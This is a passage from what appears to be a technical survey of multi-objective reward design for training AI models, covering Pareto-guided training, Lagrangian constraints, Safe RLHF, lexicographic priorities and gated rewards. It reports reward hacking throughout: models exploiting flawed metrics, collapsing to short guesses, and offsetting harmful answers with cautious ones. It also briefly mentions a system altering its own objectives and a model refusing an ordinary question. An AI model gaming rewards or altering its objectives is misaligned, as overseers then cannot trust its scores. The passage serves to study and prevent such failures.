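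In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use Pareto fronts as training targets for an image generator. They argue that a single target score for all prompts encourages reward hacking, because some prompts allow much higher scores than others. Once a model has drawn a simple scene as well as it can, it may be able to raise its score further only by exploiting flaws in the metrics.

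PG-OT therefore gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, four reward models score them, and the program keeps the images that no other image dominates as the prompt's Pareto front. During training, the program matches new images that fall short of this front to points on it. It does this by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total squared distance between scores. Training then changes the generator to reduce that distance.

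PG-OT also removes bad reward models. Two of the four were much worse than the other two at predicting which images people prefer. A vision-language model regularly inspects the generated images for early signs of gaming. When it finds them, the program drops the responsible reward model and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Training then continues on the two stronger reward models, and the program updates the fronts from new images.

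Ba and colleagues compared each trained generator with the original, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. They counted how often the new image dominated the old one on the scores, and how often the old one dominated the new:

| Training method | New dominates on two strong metrics | New dominates on all four | Old dominates on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (ratio 2:3:2:3) | 28.31% | 13.42% | 2.57% |
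| Reward soup, equal shares | 27.02% | 11.15% | 3.74% |
| One strong metric alone | 36.15% | 13.73% | 4.11% |
| Fixed fronts, all four metrics | 34.07% | 7.35% | 7.23% |
| Fixed fronts, gamed metrics removed | 38.54% | 14.89% | 4.29% |
| Full PG-OT | 47.98% | 17.10% | 2.39% |

In comparisons on 300 prompts, ten annotators also preferred PG-OT's images to those from the weighted sum 80% of the time and to those from training on the one strong metric 61% of the time.

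The fourth and fifth rows suggest that much of the benefit came from removing bad metrics. With fixed fronts and all four metrics, the new image dominated on every metric only 7.35% of the time, well below the weighted sum. Removing the gamed metrics doubled that figure.

Li and colleagues adapted PG-OT to language models in their experiments with correctness and brevity. For each group of sampled responses, their program standardised the two metrics, found the group's own front and gave every response a reward of minus its squared distance to the nearest point on it. Both models collapsed to answers of about nine tokens:

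| Training reward | pass@4, 1.7B model | pass@4, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Adapted PG-OT | 0.151 | 0.203 |

The collapse happens because dominance gives correctness no priority over brevity. If no response in a group is both correct and short, a long correct answer and a short wrong one both lie on the front and get the highest reward, zero. If every answer is wrong, the short ones make up the whole front, so training pushes towards them.

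This was only a partial test of Ba and colleagues' system. The adapted version used the Pareto front of each group instead of one prepared in advance, and it had no step for dropping a gamed metric. Dropping brevity would have prevented the collapse, but training would then have rewarded only correctness.

### The case for visible trade-offs

Some AI safety researchers favour multi-objective methods for reasons other than benchmark scores. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that objectives can act as safeguards for one another. For example, a system that pursued only human happiness might keep people in comfortable captivity, but a separate objective for autonomy would count against that.

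A reader's comment on the essay points out that even if some rule turns the objectives back into a single number, keeping them separate until then lets people inspect each value and change how the system combines them while it is running. Rame and colleagues similarly argue that when engineers fix the trade-off before training, users can't easily see what it was or who decided it, whereas a choice among finished models is open to discussion.

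In the running example, if one of the team's clients complained about wrong answers, designers with a set of policies could switch from Quick to Careful the same day.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge several problems. The objectives still need comparable scales, or one will dominate the others. Adding objectives also creates many more ways they can combine, which may make the system's behaviour harder to predict. If its objectives conflict strongly, a capable system might have an incentive to alter or remove some of them.

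### Bad policies on the front

Being Pareto-optimal is a weak recommendation. In the running example, a method that found the front perfectly would return Idle and Quick along with Careful. Lee and colleagues show a similar range of behaviour in a real language model. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed deer, ducks and other game when all the weight was on helpfulness. With even weights, it added advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, which corresponds to Idle doing nothing.

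Dominance also rules out fewer policies as the number of metrics grows. If two policies have independent random scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 50% with two metrics, 12.5% with four and about 0.2% with ten. A designer who adds metrics to catch more kinds of bad behaviour will usually have more policies left to choose from.

The front is also only as good as its metrics. By hypervolume, Quick, the team that guesses its answers, is the most valuable member of the set. Removing it would reduce the area by 0.096, compared with 0.075 for Careful and 0.070 for Balanced. Fixing the collaboration metric to count only useful messages wouldn't remove Quick from the front. Its collaboration score would drop to zero, but no other policy in the table would match it on both accuracy and efficiency.

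To check for gamed fronts, Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods, but the Rewards-in-Context front, which had looked good under the original reward models, collapsed. They infer that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure. A hypervolume calculated from the training rewards could not have revealed this.

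Someone must also choose a point, and may choose badly. Cross and colleagues showed that a reward that includes every metric can still lead to the worst point on the front. If users choose, someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask for 0% harmlessness, so developers who offer adjustable weights have to decide which parts of the front to make available.

In the running example, the designers have to decide whether 25 points of accuracy are worth 28 points of efficiency, which is the difference between Careful and Balanced. They may find that they reject every policy with an accuracy below 0.5 before looking at the other columns. In that case, they could have given the training program that threshold at the start.

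## Constrained optimisation

A threshold turns the designers' goal into a constrained decision problem, in which training maximises one expected return while keeping others at or above set levels. If J0 is the return to maximise, and J1 to Jk are returns with thresholds c1 to ck, the best policy π is the one that

maximises J0(π) while J_i(π) ≥ c_i for every i.

For something bad, such as rule violations, the constraint sets a maximum instead of a minimum. The designers in the running example could ask for the highest efficiency with an accuracy of at least 0.5, without deciding how much efficiency a point of accuracy is worth. No fixed reward ranks all policies this way, so the usual method adjusts the reward during training.

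### The Lagrangian method

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write the problem as a single expression:

L(π, μ) = J0(π) + μ1·(J1(π) − c1) + ... + μk·(Jk(π) − ck).

Each μ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight of zero or more. The aim of training is to find the policy with the largest minimum L, where the minimum is taken over the multipliers. If a policy misses a threshold, the term in brackets is negative, and a large enough multiplier can push L below any level. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the term is positive, so L is smallest when the multiplier is zero. The minimum L for a policy that meets every threshold is therefore J0, and choosing the policy with the largest minimum solves the original problem.

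In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multipliers. Lu and Jiang set out the steps for GRPO. The program starts with every multiplier at zero, samples a batch of responses and calculates separate advantages for each metric. It then compares each constrained metric's average in the batch with its threshold:

new μ = max(0, μ + step size × (threshold − average)).

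Each constrained metric has a multiplier that rises while the metric is below its threshold and falls while the metric is above it. The program multiplies each constrained metric's advantages by its multiplier, adds the results to the main metric's advantages and updates the policy as usual.

The thresholds are constants, so while the multipliers stay fixed, the policy that maximises L also maximises

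J0 + μ1·J1 + ... + μk·Jk.

This is a weighted sum again, with a weight of 1 on the main metric. The thresholds affect it only by changing the other weights. Conversely, *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the fixed length weight in its reward as a Lagrange multiplier but never updates it, so the average length is whatever that weight produces.

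### An accuracy of at least 0.5

With efficiency as the main metric and a multiplier μ on accuracy, each policy in the running example scores its efficiency plus μ times its accuracy:

| Multiplier | Careful | Quick | Balanced | Idle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.00 | Idle |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | Quick |
| 1.2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.00 | Careful and Quick tie |
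| 2 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.00 | Careful |

If the team must use one policy all the time, Balanced is the right choice, but no multiplier leads to that choice. Idle or Quick scores highest when the multiplier is below 1.2, and Careful scores highest when it is above 1.2.

If the team can mix policies, the best choice is the earlier mixture of 40% Careful and 60% Quick, with an efficiency of 0.66. The Lagrangian method leads to this mixture because both policies are optimal at a multiplier of 1.2. The team then meets the designers' threshold while sending empty messages and guessing in most of its runs.

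The multiplier also measures how much efficiency the designers would gain by relaxing the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.49 would allow slightly more Quick and raise efficiency by 0.012, which is 1.2 times the change. With a weighted sum, designers have to supply this exchange rate before training, whereas with a constraint they learn it afterwards and can reconsider the threshold if the rate looks wrong. A multiplier of zero means that the threshold doesn't reduce efficiency, because the policy would meet it anyway.

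### Multipliers that do not settle

Finding the mixture in training is harder. Suppose the team switches at once to whichever policy scores highest, and the multiplier starts at 1 with a step size of 0.3. The multiplier rises to 1.24 and then repeats this cycle:

| Multiplier | Policy | Accuracy | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | Careful | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| 1.15 | Quick | 0.30 | +0.06 |
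| 1.21 | Careful | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| 1.12 | Quick | 0.30 | +0.06 |
| 1.18 | Quick | 0.30 | +0.06 |

Over the cycle, the team uses Careful two times in five, so its average accuracy is 0.50. But the designers release the policy from a single moment, and at three moments in five that policy is Quick. Neural networks change more gradually, but Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory still guarantees convergence to a solution only for the averages of the policy and multipliers over training, not for the final policy.

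They also found the multipliers unstable in practice, so they kept them within fixed bounds and used little or no momentum in the updates. Otherwise, a multiplier stayed high for too long after the policy had met its threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates so that the final policy itself converges.

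Another remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a starting policy. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), the best policy for a given multiplier chooses each option with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^((main reward + μ × constrained reward) / η),

where η sets the strength of the penalty. A small change in the multiplier then causes only a small change in the policy. If the team starts with an even mix of the four styles and η is 0.1, a multiplier of 1.13 gives 28% Careful, 40% Quick, 28% Balanced and 4% Idle. This mixture has an accuracy of 0.50 and an efficiency of 0.64, and training can settle on it.

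The paper tests the method on choices between two candidate responses, maximising a safety score with a minimum average helpfulness of −0.6473. The starting policy fell short of the minimum by 0.2394. The trained policy missed it by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data, and its safety score was also higher than the starting policy's. (Learned models supplied both scores.)

### Stopping a reward at its useful limit

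Moskovitz and colleagues developed their method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a language model to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. This score is a proxy for real quality, and raising it often improves quality up to a point and then reduces it. Moskovitz and colleagues call that point the proxy point and use it as a threshold.

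In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely its wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other text-quality metrics as a stand-in for the true score. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. They also fitted a surface to the results to find the best combination of the two reward values. Because the rewards were correlated, this combination differed from the values at which the average peaked when each reward was used alone.

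They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while reaching both proxy points. In one version, each reward had to be at least as high as its proxy point. Once a reward passed it, its multiplier could fall to zero, but nothing pushed the reward back down, and the intent score kept rising. In the other, each reward had to equal its proxy point, so its multiplier could turn negative and penalise any excess.

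Both versions ended with better evaluation scores than training with fixed weights, and the second was slightly ahead. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers used ten runs to find the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points. The second version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. However, raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the results worse, so this method needs careful tuning too.

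It also requires some access to the true score to locate the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed by searching for the thresholds within a single run, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a second "gold" reward model in place of the true score. If that model shares the first one's flaws, the threshold will be in the wrong place.

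### Safe RLHF and its successors

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constraints to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators judged the two qualities separately, and the researchers trained a model of each. The reward model scores helpfulness, while the cost model gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

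The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and went through three rounds of data collection and training. The share of responses that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

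The improvement can't be credited to the constraint alone, because each round also added new preference data, and from the second round researchers included prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. The researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a more finely tuned fixed weight might have come closer.

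*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. Other papers constrain the length of reasoning. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the task reward within a length budget. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead shortens responses while keeping performance above a threshold, which is close to the goal in the running example. It keeps reducing the length budget during training as long as the model meets the threshold.

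Multipliers can also guide a model without retraining it. In *CAPO* (2026), a language model rewrites an agent's system prompt, and the multipliers determine which versions the program keeps. CAPO found prompts that kept agents within their limits across the tested domains, while fixed weights, Pareto selection and fixed penalties all failed to do so.

### Averages and individual cases

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible response.

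The two requirements can differ a great deal. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are unsafe. In what they call safety compensation, very cautious answers to some prompts offset harmful answers to others, just as Careful runs offset Quick ones.

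Their remedy replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that only violations count and a very safe response cannot offset an unsafe one. Training scores every response on helpfulness and penalises only the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises with each violation, up to a maximum, and never falls.

The same change makes Balanced the best policy in the running example. Suppose every run scores exactly the figures in its row, and the designers penalise each run by λ times the amount by which its accuracy falls below 0.5. Careful and Balanced have no shortfall, so Balanced scores 0.58 and Careful 0.30. Quick has a shortfall of 0.20 and scores 0.90 − 0.20λ, which is below 0.58 for any λ above 1.6. Idle drops below Balanced at an even lower λ. A mixture of Careful and Quick no longer helps, because Careful's surplus doesn't cancel Quick's shortfall. The designers don't need an exact value of λ,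 since any value above 1.6 works.

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Responses rated safe by the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on the average | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B, penalty on each violation | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, limit on the average | −6.92 | 76.74% |
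| Llama-3.2-3B, penalty on each violation | −12.43 | 91.46% |

With a limit on average cost, the Llama model averaged well below zero, but almost a quarter of its responses were still unsafe. Penalising each violation cut that share to 8.5%, and the model's helpfulness score was also higher. The method still doesn't guarantee that every response is safe. Peng and colleagues avoid the ordinary Lagrangian method here because its theory usually requires Slater's condition, which says that some policy must keep the constrained quantities strictly below their limits. No policy can do that here, because the limit is zero and the average of max(C, 0), where C is the cost, can't be negative.

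Other methods set requirements between these two. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. A limit on the average suits a shared budget, but it is less suitable for preventing harmful answers, because safe answers to some people don't help those who receive harmful ones.

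### The Lagrangian test on correctness and brevity

Li and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method, adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, in their experiments with correctness and brevity. Both models still collapsed to answers of about nine tokens. The smaller model's pass@4 was 0.140, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone, and the larger model's was 0.222, compared with 0.634.

The threshold explains part of this. It required at least half of the responses to be short but set no minimum for correctness, as a designer worried about losing correct answers would have done. The threshold in the experiment with negative answers was even less suitable. It required half of the answers to be negative, although only about 5% of the correct answers are, so a model that met it could get at most about 55% of the problems right.

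But the brevity threshold can't explain the whole failure, because much better policies also met it. With the gate that Li and colleagues designed, the smaller model gave short answers 55% of the time and correct ones 28% of the time. Under the Lagrangian method, all its answers were short but only 13% were correct, so training had failed to solve even the constrained problem it was given.

The multiplier seems to have adjusted too late. It started at 0.5 and rose at first, because only about 2% of the smaller model's answers and 1% of the larger model's were short. Once more than half of the answers were short, it fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone. By then the models were probably giving mostly guesses without working, so the correctness reward could favour luckier guesses but not bring back worked solutions.

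Standardisation may have made this worse. Li and colleagues applied the multiplier to the brevity reward and added the two rewards before GRPO divided by the standard deviation. That division cancels the size of the multiplier in any group with no correct answers, so the pressure towards short answers in those groups stopped only when the multiplier reached exactly zero. Lu and Jiang apply the multiplier after standardising each metric, so reducing it would have weakened the pressure at once. Li and colleagues didn't test that version.

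They also didn't test a minimum for correctness, the more natural choice. It might have worked if training had first raised accuracy above the minimum and only then rewarded brevity. But if the model had already stopped finding correct answers, a larger multiplier on correctness would have had no effect, because there would have been no correct answers to reward.

The method did better on two Llama models, where an answer counted as short if it had fewer than 128 tokens. Both stayed above 60% accuracy, compared with 77% for training on correctness alone. With the plain sum, the smaller model produced only bare guesses. With the reward for negative answers, the two models' pass@4 collapsed to 0.100 and 0.089.

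### Choosing thresholds and metrics

Designers may also set a threshold that no policy can meet. If they required an accuracy of 0.90 in the running example, the multiplier would grow without limit and the team would end up with Careful, whatever its efficiency. This might be acceptable, but two incompatible thresholds cause more trouble. Suppose the designers want to maximise collaboration while keeping both accuracy and efficiency at 0.70 or above. No mixture of the four policies achieves this, so both multipliers keep growing. With equal step sizes, the team would eventually average about 0.56 on accuracy and 0.59 on efficiency. Doubling the step size for accuracy would change these to 0.60 and 0.54. The step sizes would then set the exchange rate between accuracy and efficiency, even though the thresholds were meant to make such a rate unnecessary.

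To avoid this, designers need to know roughly what is achievable before they choose the thresholds. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to prefer methods that rank the metrics by priority, which don't require knowing in advance how safe a policy can be.

A threshold also works only as well as the metric it applies to. If the designers maximised accuracy and required a collaboration score of at least 0.70, the best team would follow Careful in 60% of runs and Quick in 40%. Its accuracy would be 0.60, compared with 0.80 for Careful alone, and it would send more empty messages. The threshold would still limit the damage, because raising the collaboration score above 0.70 would bring no further reward, whereas the original weighted sum favoured Quick in every run.

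Learned cost models have the same weakness. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of responses as safe or harmful, depending on the round, which leaves errors that training could exploit. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and testing, and it rated 96.1% of the best Alpaca model's responses safe, while GPT-4 rated only 72.0% safe. The two tests used mostly different prompts, and GPT-4 also gave the untrained model a lower rate (23.7% compared with 44.0%), so the gap doesn't prove that training had exploited the cost model. Still, meeting the cost model's threshold is weak evidence of how often other judges would rate the responses safe.

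## Priorities, thresholds and gates

If no policy can meet all the thresholds that designers set, at least one will go unmet. Designers can decide before training which thresholds to give up first by ranking the metrics. In a lexicographic ordering, a lower-priority metric counts only between options that tie on every higher one, just as a word's second letter affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

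The order has a large effect in the running example:

| Order of priority | Policy chosen from the four |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | Careful |
| Accuracy up to 0.5, then efficiency | Balanced |
| Violations, then accuracy, then efficiency | Careful |
| Violations, then efficiency, then accuracy | Idle |
| Collaboration first | Quick |

Careful and Idle both have a violation rate of zero, so the second metric breaks the tie. If that metric is efficiency, Idle, which does nothing, wins. In the row with a threshold, Careful and Balanced both reach an accuracy of 0.5 and count as tied, so Balanced wins on efficiency.

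### Giving up continuity

Of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a lexicographic ordering keeps completeness, transitivity and independence but gives up continuity.

Suppose we rank policies by violations first and use efficiency only to break ties. Idle then ranks above Careful, and Careful ranks above Quick. A team that follows Quick once in a million runs and Idle in the rest sometimes breaks a rule, so it ranks below Careful, which never does. If the team always follows Idle, it ranks above Careful. Continuity requires some mixture of Idle and Quick to be exactly as good as Careful, but no mixture is.

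Hausner proved in 1954 that people who keep the other three axioms can still give every outcome a score and rank lotteries by their average score. Each score is a list of numbers, and the first number that differs decides the comparison. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that two numbers are enough if some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The first number then measures the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second measures how good the other outcomes are.

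They also extend the result to sequences of events, on the assumption that past events don't change anyone's preferences about the future. The value of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. All its entries above the diagonal are zero, so a lower-priority value can never add to a higher-priority one.

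When objectives are ranked by priority and future rewards are discounted, at least one policy is optimal from every starting point and makes no random choices. Constrained optimisation guarantees neither property. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the independence axiom, which constrained goals violate. With accuracy ranked first, Careful remains the best choice even if the team may mix policies, whereas with a threshold of 0.5 the best choice was a mixture.

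They also compare the methods on a route to a target beyond an unsafe area. A penalty for risk, or a limit on risk above zero, leads to a shorter path through the area. A lexicographic ordering, or a limit of exactly zero, leads to a path around it.

### How lexicographic learning works

Skalse and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm for ranked rewards. The first learns a separate estimate, for each reward, of how much the system will collect after each action. It chooses an action in three steps:

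1. Find the highest estimate for the first reward and keep every action within a small tolerance of it.
2. Among those actions, find the highest estimate for the second reward and again keep every action within the tolerance.
3. Continue to the last reward, then pick at random from the actions that remain.

Lower-priority rewards are estimated on the assumption that the system will keep choosing from these shortlists. Otherwise, the efficiency estimate could include rewards from future shortcuts that are ruled out on accuracy grounds.

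The other kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It raises the first reward until that reward stops improving, then raises the second while Lagrange multipliers keep the first within a tolerance of the level it reached. All the stages run at once, with slower learning for lower priorities. The algorithm always maximises a weighted sum, but the weights change during training. It finds the threshold through training, so designers don't have to supply one as they do in ordinary constrained optimisation.

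Skalse and colleagues prove that the first kind converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many situations and actions, the system tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. They call the last condition quite strong, since nobody can generally know that gap before training. (Taken literally, it also excludes exact ties, where the gap is zero, although lower priorities matter only when there are ties. Presumably it means the smallest gap above zero.)

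For larger tolerances, they prove that the long-run loss on the first reward is at most

tolerance / (1 − discount factor).

With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss could reach 1, a hundred times the tolerance, because the system can give up the same small amount at every step. The second kind of algorithm has the same guarantees as its underlying training method. None of these results guarantees safe behaviour during training.

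In three simulated tasks, the researchers made safety the first priority and performance the second, and compared their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained methods. In one task, balancing a pole on a cart, a lexicographic algorithm earned the most reward among the safer policies. Two others kept the cart safer than necessary and earned less. In a grid with unsafe squares, the safest algorithm was lexicographic but never earned a reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms earned the most reward at about the same safety level as two of the constrained methods.

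The third task was to drive a car through a busy intersection. Every algorithm crashed about as often as a driver choosing actions at random, but all learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the lexicographic algorithms still improved the second reward when the first was too hard to improve. But if the first reward represents safety, designers might prefer a car that does not drive until it has learned not to crash.

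### Why thresholds break the usual recursion

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study orderings in which every metric except the last has a threshold. Before comparing two policies, they replace each score J with the smaller of J and its threshold c, so improvements beyond the threshold don't count. Designers can also use a slack, which limits how far a result can fall short of the best achievable one. In their example, a threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes, while a slack allows the trip to take up to 20% longer than the fastest possible time.

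With one threshold and one further metric, this is the constrained goal from earlier. With several thresholds, the order of priority determines how to resolve conflicts that a constrained method leaves open. Suppose the designers again want accuracy and efficiency both at 0.70 or above, which no mixture of the four policies achieves. If accuracy comes first, the answer is a mixture of 80% Careful and 20% Quick, with accuracy 0.70 and efficiency 0.42. With Lagrange multipliers, by contrast, the compromise depended on the step sizes. Tercan and Prabhu point out that designers can solve such problems as a series of constrained ones, adding thresholds in order of importance until no policy can meet the next.

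Problems with thresholds are harder to solve directly, because many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation. In that equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next situation. This works when the best way to continue doesn't depend on the rewards already collected, but with a threshold it often does.

Suppose the team has two batches of ten tasks and needs ten right answers in total before efficiency counts. If it gets seven right in the first batch, it needs only three more and can hurry, but if it gets four, it needs six more and should take more care. The second batch is the same either way, so an algorithm that looks only at the tasks ahead treats the two cases alike. Including the number of right answers so far in the algorithm's input would solve this, but it would also give the algorithm many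 more situations to learn about.

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze, where the first goal is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose the exit reward and the threshold are both 1. If future rewards are discounted, only the last step has a value of 1. Every earlier step is below the threshold, so the system ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1 because the system can always reach the exit later. Every action then meets the threshold, so the system may never leave.

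Their alternative uses gradients to improve the most important metric that is still below its threshold, and removes any part of the step that would lower a more important metric. Suppose accuracy has reached its threshold in the earlier example, where the accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and the efficiency gradient is (−2, 1). The program changes the step for efficiency from (−2, 1) to (0, 1), which leaves accuracy unchanged for very small steps. A safety margin can tilt the step slightly towards higher accuracy.

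In a maze where avoiding bad tiles was the top priority, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When reaching the exit was the top priority, only 4 of 10 did.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Priorities are simpler to set for language models, because a program can apply them to each response separately. The strictest approach rewards a response only if it meets every condition. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* to train models to reason in the language of the question. A response earns 1 if its language, format and final answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise.

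The conditions address a conflict between solving problems correctly and responding in the right language. Across ten languages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 23.8% of a set of mathematics problems, but only 6.0% of its responses were both correct and in the right language. Training with rewards for accuracy and format alone reduced the latter figure to 3.3%, because the model shifted towards English.

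An all-or-nothing reward can also leave GRPO with no signal. If a model reasons poorly in Thai, for example, every response in a group may earn nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore add hints to the training prompts, taken from another model's solution in the same language. They start with the whole solution and gradually shorten it. The hints stop once most groups contain a successful response, which happens later for languages the model knows less well.

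The LANG method raised the share of responses that were both correct and in the right language to 28.6%. Ordinary GRPO with an added reward for language consistency reached 26.3%, so the hints and the all-or-nothing rule together added 2.3 points. For a three-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.9 points.

Li and colleagues tested the same idea, which they call the AND rule, in their experiments with correctness and brevity. An answer earned a reward only if it was both correct and shorter than 200 tokens. Both models still collapsed to answers of about nine tokens, with a pass@4 of 0.142 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger.

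Guessing can explain the collapse, even though the rule never rewards a short wrong answer. A bare guess is sometimes right, while a correct solution of 300 tokens gets no reward. Before training, fewer than 1% of answers met both conditions. By the end, guesses earned the reward 12.5% of the time for the smaller model and 20.5% for the larger one, so guessing increased the reward. In the toy problem, a guess and a real attempt meet both conditions equally often, so the AND rule does not favor the attempt. LANG has no length limit, so a full solution can meet all three of its conditions, which probably makes guessing less attractive.

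### A primary-first checklist

In *EvoIdeator* (2026), researchers at Huawei and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam train a four-billion-parameter model to write research proposals. A second language model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five are primary: grounding in existing work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks and a sound method. The other four concern layout, writing, innovation and length.

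The researchers call their reward lexicographic. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items met. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all items met. This is meant to stop the secondary items from diluting the signal once the primary ones are nearly complete, but the formula has an odd effect:

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
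| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns more than a perfect proposal. If it then meets a fourth primary item, its reward falls from 7 to 4. A weighted sum that gives 5 points for each primary item and 1 for each secondary item would avoid this. One more primary item would always outweigh all four secondary ones, so individual proposals would be ranked in the intended order.

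Training still improved the proposals. According to a separate judge, 58% of the trained model's proposals had a sound method after one round of feedback, compared with 39% for the untrained model, and 35% treated risks well, compared with 19%. The trained model's proposals met an average of 1.5 primary items before feedback and about 3.2 after it. At those levels, the reward is usually the total number of items met, so we can't credit the gains to giving primary items priority.

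### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A gate gives an auxiliary reward only when the response has earned the primary one. The length reward in Kimi k1.5 is close to a gate, since a wrong answer can't earn a positive length reward. But long wrong answers are penalised, so short wrong answers still score higher, and a method that compares responses within a group would still favour short guesses.

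Li and colleagues close this gap. If P is the primary reward, A1 to Ak are the auxiliary rewards and each λ is a weight of zero or more, their gate pays

P × (1 + λ1·A1 + ... + λk·Ak) / (1 + λ1 + ... + λk).

With correctness, brevity and λ = 1, the possible rewards are:

| Response | Plain sum | AND rule | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
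| Right and short | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For other values of λ, a right but long answer earns 1/(1 + λ). The gate ranks short and long wrong answers equally, whereas a strict lexicographic ordering would rank the short ones higher. In a group of eight wrong answers, every response therefore earns zero and nothing pushes the model towards short guesses. With λ = 1, in a group with six wrong answers, one long right answer and one short right answer, the advantages are −0.54, +0.90 and +2.33 respectively.

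In the toy problem with three actions, Li and colleagues prove that the gate reverses the drift towards guessing. GRPO's average update drives the probability of a real attempt to 1 from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. This holds for every λ above zero, provided a real attempt sometimes succeeds where a guess would not. A response that earns only the auxiliary reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage is never positive. With the odds used earlier (η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9), the average reward is 0.10 for the guess and 0.51 for the attempt, whereas under the plain sum the guess had the higher average.

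The gain can still be slow if the policy starts out mostly guessing and at least one of two other conditions holds. The first is that nearly all guesses and real attempts earn both rewards, and the second is that real attempts rarely succeed otherwise. One simulation combined both conditions (η = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1) and started from a policy that favoured the guess. In that simulation, the real attempt took 1.2 million updates to reach a probability of 99%.

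The language-model results were much better than with the AND rule:

| Model and reward | pass@4 | Average length (tokens) | Short and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
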